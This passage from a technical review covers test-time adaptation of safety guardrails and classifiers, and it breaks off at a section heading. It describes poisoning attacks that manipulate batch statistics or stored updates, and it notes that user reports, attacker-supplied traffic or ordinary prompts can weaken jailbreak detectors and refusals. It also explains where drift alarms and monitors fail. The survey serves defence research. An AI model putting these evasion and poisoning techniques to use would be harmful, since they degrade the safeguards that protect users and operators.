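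The last two columns show a familiar danger of pseudo-labels, which is that retraining the detector on its own labels can make it worse. This happened, to a slight degree, when the detector started out weaker or when less of the model could change. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, to save money, also cancelled the benefit and cut detection from 99.8% to 97.8%.

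Ordinary traffic would be harder too, because jailbreaks are rarer there than in this stream, where they make up one in six prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 0.5% of the prompts the detector labels as jailbreaks in this stream are benign. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, that share would rise to about 9%, and the detector would train on all of these mislabeled prompts.

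Self-training also fails on attacks that look nothing like the old ones. The detector caught 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of those from AutoDAN, another automated attack. In a live system, it would label the rest benign and train on those wrong labels.

Piet and colleagues therefore add a second check based on what a prompt does. When a moderation service flags a reply, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others and sends each version to a model. If the replies cover at least five categories of harm, the system treats the prompt as a jailbreak. The check caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN ones. It missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the self-trained detector did, so its best use may be to find new attacks for human analysts to label.

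The method assumes that the right label for a prompt never changes. The system receives no information about the operator's wishes after the first month, so a detector trained under an old policy would keep enforcing that policy.

### What a few correct labels add

*Active test-time adaptation* asks for the right answers to a few chosen inputs and trains on them. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse what this buys. They bound how much higher the adapted model's error on the new data can be than that of the best available model:

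> excess error ≤ w₀A + B √(w₀²/λ₀ + (1 − w₀)²/(1 − λ₀))

Here λ₀ is the share of training examples that come from the old data, and w₀ is the weight they get in training. B shrinks as the total number of examples grows. A measures how far apart the old and new conditions are, and has two main parts. The first is roughly how well a classifier could tell the old inputs from the new ones. The second is 2γ, where γ is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any single classifier can achieve.

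Suppose an operator reverses its policy on 10% of requests while the traffic stays the same. The first part of A is then zero, because the inputs haven't changed. But any single classifier must be wrong about those requests under one policy or the other, so γ is at least 0.1 and A at least 0.2. If A is 0.2 and B is 0.1, the bound takes these values:

| Training data | λ₀ | w₀ | Bound on excess error |
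| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old labels only | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| One example in ten is new, all weighted equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| The same, with more weight on the new ones | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.26 |

As with the two pharmacy chains, unlabelled inputs don't reveal the change, because they provide information only about the first part of A. The second part depends on the new correct answers, and even a few labels provide some information about it.

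The theorem tightens an upper bound on the error, which doesn't guarantee a lower error. The argument needs a number of examples comparable to the complexity of the model class, which is a lot for a large network. Gui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning behaves like learning a much simpler model, which would need fewer examples. Bounds of this kind also assume a random sample of the new data, whereas active methods deliberately pick unusual inputs.

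The experiments are more encouraging. Gui and colleagues took an image classifier trained on photographs and adapted it to paintings, cartoons and sketches with fewer than 300 labels. At the end of the stream it classified 81.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 42.9% for the unadapted model and about 55% for the best label-free method. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) uses even fewer labels, choosing which batches get one. On one test set, a single label for every 320 images cut the error rate from 66.8% to 59.1%.

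A label can also be as simple as "right" or "wrong". *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and made errors 12.7% of the time. A yes-or-no comparison took them 1.6 seconds, with 0.8% errors. Binary feedback suits guardrails especially well because a guardrail gives only two verdicts, so learning that one is wrong reveals the right one. It suits written replies less well because, as Niu and colleagues point out, knowing only that a reply is wrong gives little guidance on how to revise it.

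Finding a guardrail's mistakes is the harder problem. The earlier guardrail catches 90 of 100 harmful requests among 10,000 and wrongly flags 99 legitimate ones. A reviewer who randomly sampled the requests it let through would have to read about 980, on average, to find one miss. Labeling random requests is therefore a poor way to learn about rare harms, and an estimate of where the classifier is likely to be wrong is very useful.

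### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) build such an estimate and use it to adapt a guardrail to an operator's written policy. The guardrail receives a prompt and the assistant's reply, and passes or blocks the pair. A language-model judge applies the operator's policy to a sample of pairs offline, and its verdicts serve as the correct answers. The guardrail stays frozen, while two small probes read its internal activations and estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with the policy.

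One probe checks pairs that the guardrail passed, and another checks pairs that it blocked. The signs of error differ because a wrong pass is a missed violation, while a wrong block is unnecessary. If a probe estimates that a verdict has less than a one-half probability of being right, the system reverses it. Separate probes gave better agreement with the policy than one shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

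Agreement with the judge rose in all six combinations of three guardrails and two datasets. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe pairs that the guardrails had passed. In the combination with the largest gain, agreement rose from 78.7% to 92.0%, but the share of safe pairs blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. That share fell in three of the other combinations.

In an experiment that resembles a change of policy, Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that makes agreeing to help with a harmful request a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the guardrails had never been trained on such a rule. On one dataset, they caught about twelve percentage points fewer of these violations than of the familiar kinds, and the probes brought detection to within 1.8 points of the familiar level. On the other dataset, a gap remained. The probes can only use distinctions that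 the guardrail's activations already contain, so this is closer to elicitation than to teaching a new concept. But the labels identified which distinction the operator now cares about, and unlabelled traffic could not have provided that information.

#### Raising an alarm without labels

The probes also serve as a drift alarm. The system counts the pairs with a high estimated chance of error, and the alarm goes off if the count stays above its normal level. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on one guardrail, Llama-Guard-3, with ten categories of harm absent from the probes' training data. In each run, one category's share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 pairs.

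The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By that point about 420 pairs from the new category would have arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 streams where nothing had changed. A standard statistical test on the scores detected all 100 campaigns slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but with no false alarms, so the special alarm isn't clearly better.

Neither alarm would go off if the policy changed but the traffic stayed the same. This is less of a problem when the operator changes its own rules, because it can order new labels that day. It is more dangerous when users or regulators change what they consider acceptable and nobody tells the operator.

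#### Repairing the probes first

After an alarm, the judge labels 300 pairs and the system retrains the probes. The system accepts the retrained probes if detection and over-blocking on a separate block of 300 pairs are both within five percentage points of their old levels. Otherwise, the judge labels more pairs, for up to four rounds. The system recommends fine-tuning the guardrail only if the probes still fail after that.

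The probes passed in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. This result is weaker than the word "repair" suggests, because retraining improved detection in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test block is also so small that its estimate of detection has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about the size of the tolerance. Some of the accepted probes had presumably lost little to begin with, and others may have passed by luck.

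When labels were limited only by the available data, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 failed even with up to 3,720 labels. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guardrail on 480 labelled pairs in one of these 13. This raised its detection by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it then blocked too many safe pairs. Adding freshly trained probes brought all five runs within the standard. They tried this on only one episode, so we don't know how often it would work.

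The most troubling result is that in two of five attack sequences, a later campaign triggered no alarm. After each repair, the system treats the current traffic, including the attack, as its new baseline. Without an alarm there is no audit, and so no labels to show whether the guardrail still works.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updates a toxicity classifier's weights through a small adapter. It monitors several safety-specific measures as well as the general wording of comments, since monitoring wording alone missed some harmful shifts. It trains on likely misses, likely false alarms and borderline cases. On a deliberately difficult set of hateful comments, detection rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. But the experiments used true labels both to measure the rise in misses and to choose the training examples. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a live system may not have those labels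 in time, and suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signals instead.

### Turning user reports into rules

Users are an inexpensive but incomplete source of labels. *LiSA*, by Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), uses their occasional reports of wrong decisions to adapt a guardrail. The guardrail protects AI agents that handle private data or take actions, and it decides whether to allow each action. LiSA keeps the guardrail's weights fixed and gives it a memory of written rules.

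At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns that day's reports into at most three general rules. One rule in the experiments was that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential jobs. When a new request resembles a stored rule that has enough evidence behind it, LiSA adds the rule to the guardrail's prompt.

The gate works as follows. If s reports or later outcomes support a rule and c contradict it, LiSA treats the rule's true accuracy as uncertain, with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. It uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of that distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile is

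> 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 0.549 after four supporting cases and 0.607 after five. A rule therefore needs five in its favour, or about seven if there is one against. A gate based on plain accuracy would give a rule with one success the same perfect score as a rule with fifty.

General rules go wrong near exceptions. For example, colleagues may usually discuss routine work, but they need a reason to discuss a client's insurance details. When similar cases have received opposite labels, LiSA writes narrow rules for each label and gives them to the guardrail without any gate.

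Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day and every mistake reported. The table gives F1 scores (1 is best), averaged over the two decisions and three benchmarks.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, no gate | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

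When all reports were correct, removing the narrow rules lowered LiSA's score to 0.931. Removing the gate hardly changed it, but lowered it to 0.854 when 20% of the reports were wrong.

However, the gate is easier to pass than the arithmetic implies. LiSA writes each day's rules from all of that day's reports together, and counts every report with a matching label as support, whatever its subject. If eight of nine reports call for refusal, a rule prompted by just one of those eight starts with eight in favour and one against, and takes effect at once. The ungated exceptions are even more vulnerable, because a single false report can create one if it is similar to a case with the opposite label.

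### Whose answers the guardrail learns

Kim and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors partly cancelled out. Errors in real user reports would mostly go in one direction, because a user who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to complain.

The same guardrail wrongly blocks 99 of the 10,000 requests and rightly blocks 90. Suppose a fifth of all blocked users complain, whatever they had asked for, and nobody reports a miss. The operator then receives about 20 justified complaints and 18 unjustified ones. All 38 push the guardrail toward allowing more. A gate that counts agreement can't correct this, because the unjustified complaints agree with the justified ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out delayed, correlated and systematically noisy reports.

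Honest users can also disagree with the operator. Customers of the pharmacy chain that forbids dosage questions may sincerely report each refusal as a mistake. A guardrail that learned from these reports would end up enforcing the other chain's policy. It seems safer to have a reviewer check reports against the operator's policy and store only the reviewed labels. At 38 reports per 10,000 requests, a small service could review every report, and a large one could review a sample.

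Replacing users with a language-model judge removes the influence of users' motives but adds the judge's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu rescored their six combinations against human labels that the probes had never used. The corrections moved agreement with these labels towards the judge's own level of agreement with them. This improved four combinations or made little difference to them, but the other two had started above the judge's level and got worse.

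#### Checking feedback before storing it

A second model can review corrections before the system learns from them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try this with a robot that handles objects on a table in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*. The system keeps a library of written safety rules and selects those relevant to the task and scene. A planner proposes actions, and an inspector model either approves the plan or returns a corrected one with a full list of the rules that should have applied. A separate reviewer then accepts or rejects the correction. The system uses accepted corrections to retrain the rule selector and the inspector, and adds any new rules to the library.

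Wu and colleagues processed 50 scenes in five groups of ten, testing the system on each group before it learned from that group. People judged the final plan safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 of the ten scenes in successive groups. These results show no clear trend, and the groups differed in difficulty. They also didn't run the system without the reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown. GPT-5.5 was both planner and reviewer, so the two roles are likely to share blind spots. If the inspector overlooks a hazard, there is no correction to review.

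#### When labels arrive late

Reviewing takes time, and the model may have changed by the time a label arrives. Huzaifa and colleagues found that active methods for image classifiers degrade sharply when labels are late. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that needs at most one label per batch, but still lists annotation delay as a limitation.

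Guardrails may tolerate delay better when attacks spread slowly. In one of Piet and colleagues' tests, detectors started with one week of labels and retrained only every two months. When retrained on human labels, they still caught 99.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. When retrained on their own labels, they caught 95.5%, the same as a detector that never retrained. The human labels covered every prompt, though, so the test doesn't show how well a few late labels would work.

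## Test streams chosen by an adversary

When a model adapts to its inputs, anyone who supplies them can influence how it treats other people's inputs. An attacker can fool a frozen classifier with a doctored picture, but only on that picture. If the classifier adapts, the picture can also change its answers to ordinary pictures from other users. *Poisoning* means placing inputs in the test stream, or in stored reference data, so that adaptation does damage. All the attacks and defences described below were measured on image classifiers.

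An adversary's inputs can influence a model's predictions on other inputs through shared batch statistics. When a method recomputes normalisation averages on each batch, as AdaBN does, every input affects the averages used for the others. The effect is immediate, and it ends with the batch if the method stores nothing.

An attacker can also influence later users through stored updates, because a malicious input changes the weights or running averages and the change remains after the attacker has left. Tent is vulnerable to both kinds of influence because it predicts with the current batch's averages and then makes lasting changes to the scales and shifts. MEMO avoids both by adapting to one image at a time and discarding the changes afterward.

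### Ten inputs in a batch of 200

If an attacker supplies m of the n inputs in a batch, and the activations of those inputs in some channel are L above the mean of the other inputs, the batch mean rises by mL/n. For example, if a batch of 200 has 190 ordinary activations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's ten are all 20, the mean rises by 10 × 20/200 = 1. The average squared activation is (190 × 1 + 10 × 400)/200 = 20.95, so the variance is 20.95 − 1² = 19.95 and the standard deviation is about 4.5.

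An ordinary activation of 2, normally strong evidence for a feature, now becomes (2 − 1)/4.5 ≈ 0.2, and an activation of 0 becomes about −0.2. The later layers were trained with these two values 2 apart, but they are now about 0.4 apart.

The median hardly moves because it depends on the order of the values, not on the size of the largest ones. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) therefore subtract the median instead of the mean in *MedBN*. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, but that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious.

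The table extends the example to larger numbers of malicious inputs.

| Malicious inputs | Batch mean | Batch median | Ordinary 2 after normal correction | Ordinary 2 after MedBN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.97 | −0.61 | 0.09 |

With 40 malicious inputs, the normal correction makes a strong feature look weaker than average. MedBN keeps the feature's value positive but still shrinks it a great deal, because it divides by a scale based on the average squared distance from the median, and the malicious values inflate that average. Park and colleagues also tried a scale based on the median distance, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

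### The first attacks

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to measure what an attacker could do through a shared batch. They tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 pictures. In each trial they picked an ordinary picture and a wrong label at random. Without altering that picture, they added malicious pictures to the batch to make the adapted model give it the wrong label. Their attacker, who resembles a malicious insider, knows the model's current weights, can see the rest of the batch and can submit any valid image.

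The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label, in per cent.

| Test set | Malicious pictures out of 200 | New averages only | Tent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 |

The attack exploited only the batch averages, and Tent's weight updates did little to weaken it.

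In an attack meant to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious pictures in an ImageNet-C batch raised Tent's error on the other 180 from 45.5% to 75.0%. An attacker can also target a single picture and do less visible damage. One such attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other benign pictures fell by only about two points.

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, studied attacks on models that store their test-time updates. Their attacker sees neither the target model's weights nor its answers, but knows which adaptation method it uses and has data similar to its training data. They attacked four methods: the online version of test-time training; DUA, which keeps running averages of normalisation statistics; Tent; and RPL, which trains on pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates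 some wrong labels.

Ten poisoned pictures cut one DUA model's accuracy on clean pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%. Test-time training was also fragile. One model classified 30.9% of blurred pictures correctly after 50 poisoned pictures and 27.0% after 100, compared with 61.9% for the frozen model. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the size of the update, since test-time training changes the whole feature extractor. Tent and RPL were more robust. Forty poisoned batches, or 8,000 pictures, lowered accuracy on foggy pictures by 12.5 percentage points for Tent and 7.7 for RPL.

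These tests fed the model only poisoned pictures. The damage was smaller in mixed streams. When each batch had a 20% chance of being poisoned, Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the type of picture.

#### Why the order matters

Cong and colleagues gave a DUA model 500 benign and 500 poisoned pictures. When the poisoned pictures came first, the model's final accuracy on blurred pictures was 66.2%, better than the frozen model's 58.1%. When they came last, its final accuracy was 44.4%.

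DUA's update rule explains most of this. Each new picture moves the stored averages a small part of the way towards its own:

> new average = (1 − r) × old average + r × the picture's average

After about a hundred pictures, r settles at roughly 0.005, so the next 500 pictures leave only 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8% of whatever was stored before them. An attack can therefore erase useful adaptation as quickly as benign pictures erase the effects of an attack. The other three methods also recovered when enough benign pictures followed. Cong and colleagues point out that even a temporary drop could cause an accident.

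### Giving the attacker more realistic access

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that both studies overstated the danger. In the first study, the attacker could read the model's current weights and other people's inputs, which users of a cloud service normally can't do. In the second, as Su and colleagues describe it, the attacker could deliver all the poisoned pictures before ordinary adaptation began, which users usually can't do either.

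Su and colleagues assume an attacker that has a copy of the source model, which is often public, and sees the service's predictions for the inputs it submits. The attacker uses both to maintain a local imitation of the adapting model. It can't see anyone else's inputs, and it has to submit its own while the service is running. Su and colleagues adapted the two earlier attacks to these rules and added two of their own. The table shows the error, in per cent, on benign CIFAR-10-C pictures. The unadapted model's error on these pictures is 43.8%.

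| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Stronger of the two new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

ROID repeatedly mixes the adapted weights with the source model's. It and CoTTA barely suffered under any of these attacks.

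Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. That holds for the older attacks and for the more careful methods, but under the new attacks Tent and EATA did worse than no adaptation. The result also depends on the test set. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%, while CoTTA's error rose by nearly six points under a standard attack not designed for adaptation.

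The attacker in these tests also had a lot of power in some respects. It supplied half of the stream and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, compared with about 13% in Cong and colleagues' experiments.

### Attacks on single inputs

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, keep most of these restrictions but reach a more worrying result. Their attacker has the source model but doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses and can't see other users' inputs. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen label to any picture with a certain mark, such as a small patch, while treating unmarked pictures normally. Without the attacker's other inputs in the batch, marked CIFAR-10-C pictures got the chosen label only about 3% of the time.

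When those inputs made up half of each batch, the rate rose to 79–96% across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark. On ImageNet-C it was 88–97%. The methods included EATA and SAR, which have filters meant to keep out doubtful inputs.

An operator would have trouble noticing this attack. Older attacks that push a whole class towards one label produce a visible surplus of that label, but this one left the overall mix of predictions close to normal. Two other statistics that need no labels, the spread of entropies and the agreement between altered copies, did shift somewhat. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test every kind of monitor, and they list monitors for drift over time and for unusual internal features among those left to try.

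### Which assumptions matter most

The studies measure different things, since making a model give one image a chosen label is a different task from raising its error rate on all images. Even so, differences in their assumptions explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | Knows the current weights | Sees others' inputs | Where the malicious inputs arrive | Usual share of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
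| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In the victim's batch | 2.5% to 20% of the batch |
| Cong and colleagues | No | No | Before the test pictures | All of the stream, less in mixed tests |
| Su and colleagues | No, but has the source model | No | Mainly between benign batches | 50% of the stream |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | No, but has the source model | No | In the victim's batch | 50% of the batch |

Knowing the current weights seems to help an attacker less than one might expect. Su and colleagues' strongest attack raised Tent's error to 73.9% using the local imitation and to 73.6% using the real weights. The gap was larger for EATA, whose error reached 45.2% with the imitation and 52.3% with the real weights. Keeping the deployed weights secret is therefore a weak defence if the source model is public and users can see the predictions.

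An attacker who sees the benign inputs can tailor the malicious ones to a particular batch, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack worked without seeing them. It probably matters more whether malicious and benign inputs share a batch. Su and colleagues describe placing poisoned batches between benign ones, in which case the poisoned inputs can affect the benign ones mainly through stored updates. They also warn that attacks like Wu and colleagues' may exploit the current batch's averages more than the adaptation itself. That distinction matters little to an operator who uses batch averages, because the victim receives the wrong answer either way.

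In every study that varied the attacker's share of the test batch, the attack's success depended heavily on it. When Nguyen and Nguyen drew the share for each batch at random between 10% and 50%, their success rate on marked pictures fell to about 60%. When most draws were close to 10%, it fell to about 38%. These rates are much lower than their main result but still far above the 3% without an attack.

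### What the defences recover

MedBN works well against the attacks Park and colleagues designed it to resist. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, it cut the attack success rate against Tent on CIFAR-10-C from 72.4% to 18.4%. With 20 on ImageNet-C, it cut the rate from 91.5% to 0.4%. Without an attack, MedBN lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C, measured with new averages and no weight updates.

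MedBN recovers less when the attacker wants errors of any kind. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised the error rate on benign images from 14.9% to 31.0%, and MedBN lowered it to 22.3%, undoing about half of the increase.

Nguyen and Nguyen found that their attack still had a success rate of 72% to 84% against MedBN. They explain that the attacker prepares the inputs on the source model, where ordinary averages make the search easy, and that the effects carry over to medians. The attacker's share of each batch may be just as important, because it was half, and Park and colleagues' theorem protects the median only when the share is below half.

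#### Filters and slow updates

Filtering by confidence fails when the model makes confident predictions on the malicious inputs. Park and colleagues started with batches that were 20% malicious and found that at least 15% of the inputs that passed two such filters were malicious. SAR's search for flat regions, which guards against large and noisy gradients, offered little protection because the malicious inputs produced small gradients.

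Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation and tested the result against both of their attacks. One attack uses pictures that leave the model unsure, and the other uses pictures that make it confidently wrong. The table shows the error on benign CIFAR-10-C pictures, in per cent.

| Defences | Attack with unsure predictions | Attack with confident errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
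| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Entropy filter | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Filter and agreement between altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Filter, agreement and a slowly averaged teacher | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The filter removes many of the pictures classified with low confidence but few of those classified wrongly with high confidence. The full combination returns the error to about the level of Tent without an attack (19.7%). Adding random restoration of weights does not improve the result further.

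A slowly updated teacher is less reliable against an attacker who plans for it. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, CoTTA's defences cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious inputs, not optimised against CoTTA, raised it to about 41%. Averaging cancels random changes to the model, but not changes that keep moving it in the same direction. Averaged teachers had already failed on long streams without any attacker.

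#### Other options

Wu and colleagues mixed the batch averages with those stored from training, and used only the stored averages in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C this cut the attack's success by about half with little loss of accuracy, but they warn that an attacker could compensate by adding more pictures. Cong and colleagues tried four defences that target the poisoned pictures. Compressing the pictures, resizing them at random or reducing their range of colours did not prevent the damage. Training the model on malicious examples first prevented it, but lowered accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

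A newer approach is to clean up the prediction before the method learns from it. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) make several copies of each picture, blurring or otherwise smoothing them to weaken any hidden disturbance. They compare the model's internal features across the original and the copies, drop the version that agrees least with the others, and average the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The adaptation method then learns from this average. They report better resistance to attack on three image datasets, with competitive accuracy on clean images. The approach relies on smoothing to weaken the attack without removing the evidence for the right answer, and there may be no equally safe way to "blur" a written request.

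### What carries over to language models

None of these studies attacked a language model, so most of what follows is reasoning from how the systems work.

Shared batch statistics should matter less for an assistant, because most language models normalise each token separately. The problem returns if a safety component computes its statistics from recent traffic. For example, if a guardrail flags a constant share of requests, one person sending many high-scoring requests would raise the threshold for everyone. Stored reference data can be just as vulnerable. Shire and Kim found that ten planted prompts in a thousand nearly disabled a guardrail.

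For stored updates, the exposure depends on who shares the part that changes:

| What the system changes | Whom one person's inputs can affect |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings or weights that it restores after each request | Mainly that person |
| A memory that belongs to one user | That user, in later sessions too |
| An adapter or set of rules for one company | Everyone who uses that company's assistant |
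| Weights or a threshold for the whole service | Everyone |

Isolation protects other users, but it doesn't prevent misuse. In the image studies, the attacker and the victim are different people. A person who wants an assistant to answer a harmful request is attacking the safeguards for their own benefit, and a private, temporary update may be all they need. In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, adapting to the prompt alone weakened refusals, even though they reset the weights after each request. Isolation also doesn't exclude text from other people, because a request may include a web page or an email that somebody else wrote, and that text would influence the update too.

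Pooling updates from separate copies of a model removes some of the protection that keeping them separate provides. In *federated* systems, many devices each adapt their own model and combine some of what they learn. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents a threat model and a poisoning attack for this setting.

Poisoned requests also don't have to look harmful. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary instructions were the ones that weakened refusals, so a filter that removed only harmful requests from a shared training stream could miss the most damaging inputs.

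An attacker may also want to cause more refusals. Someone who could trigger a run of false detections on one legitimate subject might train TIM's adapter to refuse that subject for all users. TIM's experiments did not test this attack.

Sharing an adapter among fewer users exposes fewer people to an attack but gives each attacker more influence over the updates. Someone who sends 100 requests a day supplies 1% of the stream in a service that receives 10,000. If the operator keeps a separate adapter for a customer with 200 requests a day, the same person supplies half of that adapter's stream. The 50% share in the image studies seems unrealistic for a large service but is plausible for a small one, or for an adapter that serves only a rarely used language, such as one meant to restore refusals in Yoruba. An operator could limit how much any one account contributes to an update, but this helps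 only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

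## Detecting harmful adaptation and undoing it

An operator whose model adapts in use rarely has correct answers to compare with its outputs, so they usually can't measure directly whether an update has made the model worse. Researchers have built alarms that estimate the damage mainly from the model's own predictions, along with some examples collected before deployment. They have tested these alarms on image classifiers. The evidence on language models comes from frozen models and ordinary fine-tuning.

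### An alarm built on uncertainty

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, compare the adapting model's error over the whole stream so far with the source model's error on ordinary data. If pₖ is the model in use at step k, and Rₖ(pₖ) is its error rate on the inputs at that step, then the *running risk* after t steps is

> R̄ₜ = [R₁(p₁) + R₂(p₂) + … + Rₜ(pₜ)] / t

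The alarm should go off when the running risk exceeds the source model's error by more than a chosen tolerance, usually 5 percentage points in their experiments. The operator knows neither quantity exactly, so the method works with bounds:

1. Before deployment, measure the source model's error on 1,000 labelled examples and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper bound U.
2. In use, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk after each batch.
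3. Raise the alarm if Lₜ is greater than U plus the tolerance.

With their settings, the margin in U is about 6 points. If the source model's measured error is 20%, the alarm goes off once Lₜ passes 31%.

The lower bound has to allow for repeated checking. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so an operator who computes a new one after every batch will probably get a wrong one eventually. Schirmer and colleagues instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds wide enough that all of them hold at once with the chosen probability.

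#### Replacing the missing labels

With labels, Lₜ would come from counting errors. Without them, the method uses the model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of its top answer. Call a prediction suspicious if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold λ. Some suspicious predictions are right and some errors are not suspicious, so

> error rate = suspicious − (suspicious but right) + (wrong but not suspicious)

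where each term is a share of all predictions. The operator can observe only the first term on the stream. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the second term is no larger than its value on ordinary data plus the third term. It follows that

> error rate ≥ suspicious share on the stream − (suspicious but right) share on ordinary data

For example, if 10% of predictions on ordinary data are suspicious but correct, and 45% of predictions on the stream are suspicious, the error rate on the stream is at least 35%. Subtracting a margin for sampling error from this bound gives Lₜ.

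Tent lowers the model's uncertainty whether or not its answers improve, so a fixed uncertainty threshold λ would flag fewer predictions even as the model got worse. After every update, the method therefore runs the adapted model on the stored labelled examples and chooses the λ that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses (20% in the experiments). The operator can't check the assumption without labels from the stream. There is also no guarantee that the alarm goes off in time when the model gets worse.

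The running average is one source of delay. Suppose the model's error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 60%. The running average takes about 380 more batches to pass 31%, even if the operator can measure it perfectly. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

#### How the alarm performed

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR. It did not go off on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the limit. On severely corrupted photographs, it went off in fewer than 25 batches of 32 images each. It also detected the rise in error when a classifier trained on school portraits from 1930 to 1969 was applied to portraits from 1970 onwards. A simpler alarm that used uncertainty as the error rate missed this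 rise with every adaptation method.

They also made Tent collapse by giving it a very large step size. The model soon put every picture in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, so its uncertainty alone might have looked normal. The stored labels probably helped, because if the model gets nearly all the stored examples wrong, the best λ is so low that nearly every prediction counts as suspicious.

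The alarm failed under severe shifts with methods that adapt only the last layer, because their uncertainty varied too little between inputs. Using an input's distance from the nearest class centre instead of uncertainty gave much better bounds. The best stand-in for error therefore depends on the adaptation method.

A language model's confidence may be a poor stand-in for correctness. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored a frozen 7-billion-parameter model as it solved mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a separate verifier detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities detected about half. Separate verifiers can also fail. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes monitors that reason before scoring a text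 and run out of tokens before giving a score.

### Betting on a change in entropy

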